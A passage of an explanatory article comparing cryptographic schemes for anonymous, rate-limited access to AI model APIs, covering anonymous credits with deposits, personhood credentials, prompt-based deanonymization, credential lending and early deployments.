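Suppose *s* = 5 and a ticket has *a* = 3. The first prompt gives *x* = 2, so the customer reveals *y* = 5 + 3 × 2 = 11. The provider can't work out the secret from this one point, because *s* = 1 with *a* = 5 also fits, as does *s* = 9 with *a* = 1. If the customer uses the ticket again for a prompt with *x* = 4, the second point has *y* = 17. Two points determine a line:

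- *a* = (17 − 11) ÷ (4 − 2) = 3
- *s* = 11 − 3 × 2 = 5

Anyone who knows the secret can claim the deposit, so the customer loses it. An honest customer would have used a new ticket for the second prompt, perhaps with *a* = 8, which gives *y* = 37. The line through (2, 11) and (4, 37) gives *s* = −15, which is wrong, so honest use doesn't expose the secret. Each request also carries a scrambled version of *a*, called the nullifier. It repeats only if the ticket does, so the provider can tell when two requests share a ticket.

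A single provider could refuse a repeated nullifier, so the penalty is more useful when several brokers accept the same tickets and compare their records only later. They could then enforce a shared cap without learning the customer's name.

Crapis and Buterin also want to punish customers who break a provider's rules, for example by asking for help building a weapon. The customer puts down a second sum. The provider can have it destroyed but can't keep it, and so doesn't profit from false accusations. Each case goes on a public record. It isn't clear from the main proposal how the contract would find the right sum to destroy, because the nullifier is designed not to reveal whose deposit is behind a request.

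Replies to the proposal described other weaknesses. Customers could deliberately expose their own secrets and take back the deposit before the provider had collected its payment. The suggested fix was to freeze the money for a while. In an alternative version of the scheme, the provider could link a customer's requests, and Crapis changed that version.

### One credential per person

Anonymous credits limit what someone can do with one deposit, but a person with more money can make more deposits. To cap a person's total use, the system has to detect when two accounts belong to the same person.

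Adler and colleagues propose personhood credentials for enforcing such caps. An issuer, such as a government, gives each person at most one credential. The holder can then prove to a service that they have a valid credential without revealing which one. Each service sees a different pseudonym for the holder. A model provider could therefore reject a second account from the same person, but it couldn't link the person's account to one they hold at another company, even with the issuer's help.

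The issuer still has to check, perhaps using a passport or tax number, that it hasn't already given the person a credential. This identity check happens once, away from the provider, and the issuer should store as little as possible. But if issuers rely on government documents, people without them remain excluded.

Adler and colleagues prefer several competing issuers, because a single one would have too much power over who can go online. This loosens the cap, because one person gets a separate allowance for each issuer the provider accepts. A corrupt issuer could do more damage by issuing keys to people who don't exist, so providers would need to audit issuers and reject those they don't trust.

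A per-person cap makes little sense for a software firm that serves thousands of users through one account. The firm would need a different kind of credential, or each user would have to present their own.

### What the prompts give away

Text sent with an anonymous key can still reveal who the user is. Liu gives the example of someone who uploads a CV and then has an hour-long therapy session with the model. Even ordinary writing can identify its author. *Automated Deanonymization is Here* (jefftk, 2026) reports that the writer Kelsey Piper found Claude Opus 4.7 could identify her from short samples of her prose. Chat programs also usually resend the earlier conversation with each new message, so a provider can link the messages even if each came with a different ticket.

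A former Hugging Face engineer who replied to Crapis and Buterin warned that a provider could also group requests by the length and timing of the answers. He suggested selling answers in a few fixed sizes at flat prices, which he estimated would cost customers 20 to 40% more. Another reply to *ZK API Usage Credits* noted that the deposit is public and that a currency exchange may know who made it.

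These leaks weaken anonymity, but someone who asks a short, common question still gets real protection. The leaks also give providers some means of catching organised abuse. For example, the instruction shared by Alibaba's alleged accounts would have been just as visible in anonymous requests.

### Caps, reports and bans

The three designs differ in which functions of an ordinary access key they preserve.

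| Function | Blind-signed tokens sold to named buyers | Anonymous credits | Personhood credentials |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usage cap | On each buyer's purchases from one broker | On each deposit | On each person, for each accepted issuer |
| Report by named customer | How much each buyer bought, but not how they used it | No | No |
| Ban on whoever sent a harmful request | No | Loss of the second sum, if the contract can find it | Yes, at that service |
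| Ban on a person on a list | Refusal to sell more tokens | No | Only if the issuer checks the list |

A broker that sells blind-signed tokens can check names at purchase, which would satisfy a rule that only limits who may buy access. But it can't cancel one person's unspent tokens, because it doesn't know which tokens are theirs. If the government adds a customer to a sanctions list, the broker can either wait for that customer's tokens to expire or change its signing key, which cancels everyone's tokens.

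None of the designs could produce the reports on training runs that Commerce proposed in 2024, because those reports had to name the customer. A broker could attach each customer's encrypted name to every request and let a court order its release. That would violate Adler and colleagues' requirement that nobody can trace a holder's activity, and customers would have to trust whoever could decrypt the names.

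Providers can check some legal conditions without knowing a user's name. Adler and colleagues note that holders could combine a personhood credential with other credentials, such as proof of where they live. If users had already held credentials proving they were US persons, Anthropic could have kept serving them after the June order without learning who they were.

### Lending and selling credentials

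Davidson and colleagues describe a "hoarding attack", in which many people collect tokens and give them to one user, who then exceeds the per-person limit. Adler and colleagues expect "authentication farms" if people can secretly lend their credentials. They recommend expiry dates or regular checks that the original holder still has the credential, but a willing seller can pass those checks.

Theft of an untraceable credential is also harder to notice. *Anonymous credentials*, a cryptography blog post, warns that a thief can clone one many times without detection. A rate-limiting nullifier limits the damage because all the copies share one allowance, and any two that use the same ticket expose the secret, but the victim may lose the deposit.

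The deposit discourages selling a secret, because the buyer could use the secret to claim the seller's deposit. But a careful seller would keep the secret and forward buyers' prompts, as a relay does.

A deposit makes large-scale evasion much more expensive only if the provider catches it. If each of the 24,000 accounts in Anthropic's February report had required a $100 deposit, the developers would have had to set aside $2.4 million. At 5% interest, they would have lost about $10,000 a month in interest if nobody caught them, and the full $2.4 million if they had forfeited every deposit. An anonymous system would have made them harder to catch, because Anthropic relied partly on account metadata that such a system is designed to hide. A $100 deposit would also be a serious obstacle for many students.

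### Trials so far

No major model provider appears to accept anonymous credentials in place of an account. Aquamarine Oak (2025), a user of the smaller AI service Venice, asked it to offer blind-signed credits, and the idea is in the backlog on the company's public list of requests. Developers at Zeko, a blockchain project, built a demonstration of most of Crapis and Buterin's proposal but left out the rate limit and the loss of deposits, which they expected to slow down proofs.

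Personhood systems have more users, but they are not used to meter AI. Adler and colleagues report that the Canadian province of British Columbia already issues a similar credential, and that Worldcoin had six million sign-ups by July 2024. They did not assess whether Worldcoin and its rivals meet the paper's privacy requirements. Persona, which runs Anthropic's ID checks, has described a system called Relay that uses Privacy Pass and blind signatures. A website would learn a verified fact about a user, but the company that did the check would not learn what the user was doing. Anthropic does not appear to use Relay.

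Liu and Chi's project comes closest to an anonymous version of a broker-issued key. Open Anonymity says users of the project's working chat program, OA Chat, present blind-signed tickets to a "station", which issues temporary, single-use API keys. Liu says the layer between user and provider must not see prompts or answers. According to Open Anonymity's documentation for OA Chat, software in a sealed hardware enclave uses evidence from the provider's own API to check that each station follows the rules.

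The provider can trace a dangerous request sent this way to a station but not to a person. The station can't identify the sender either, unlike a relay, which may know its customers. The provider can either block the station, which cuts off all its users, or accept that the sender can return with another ticket.
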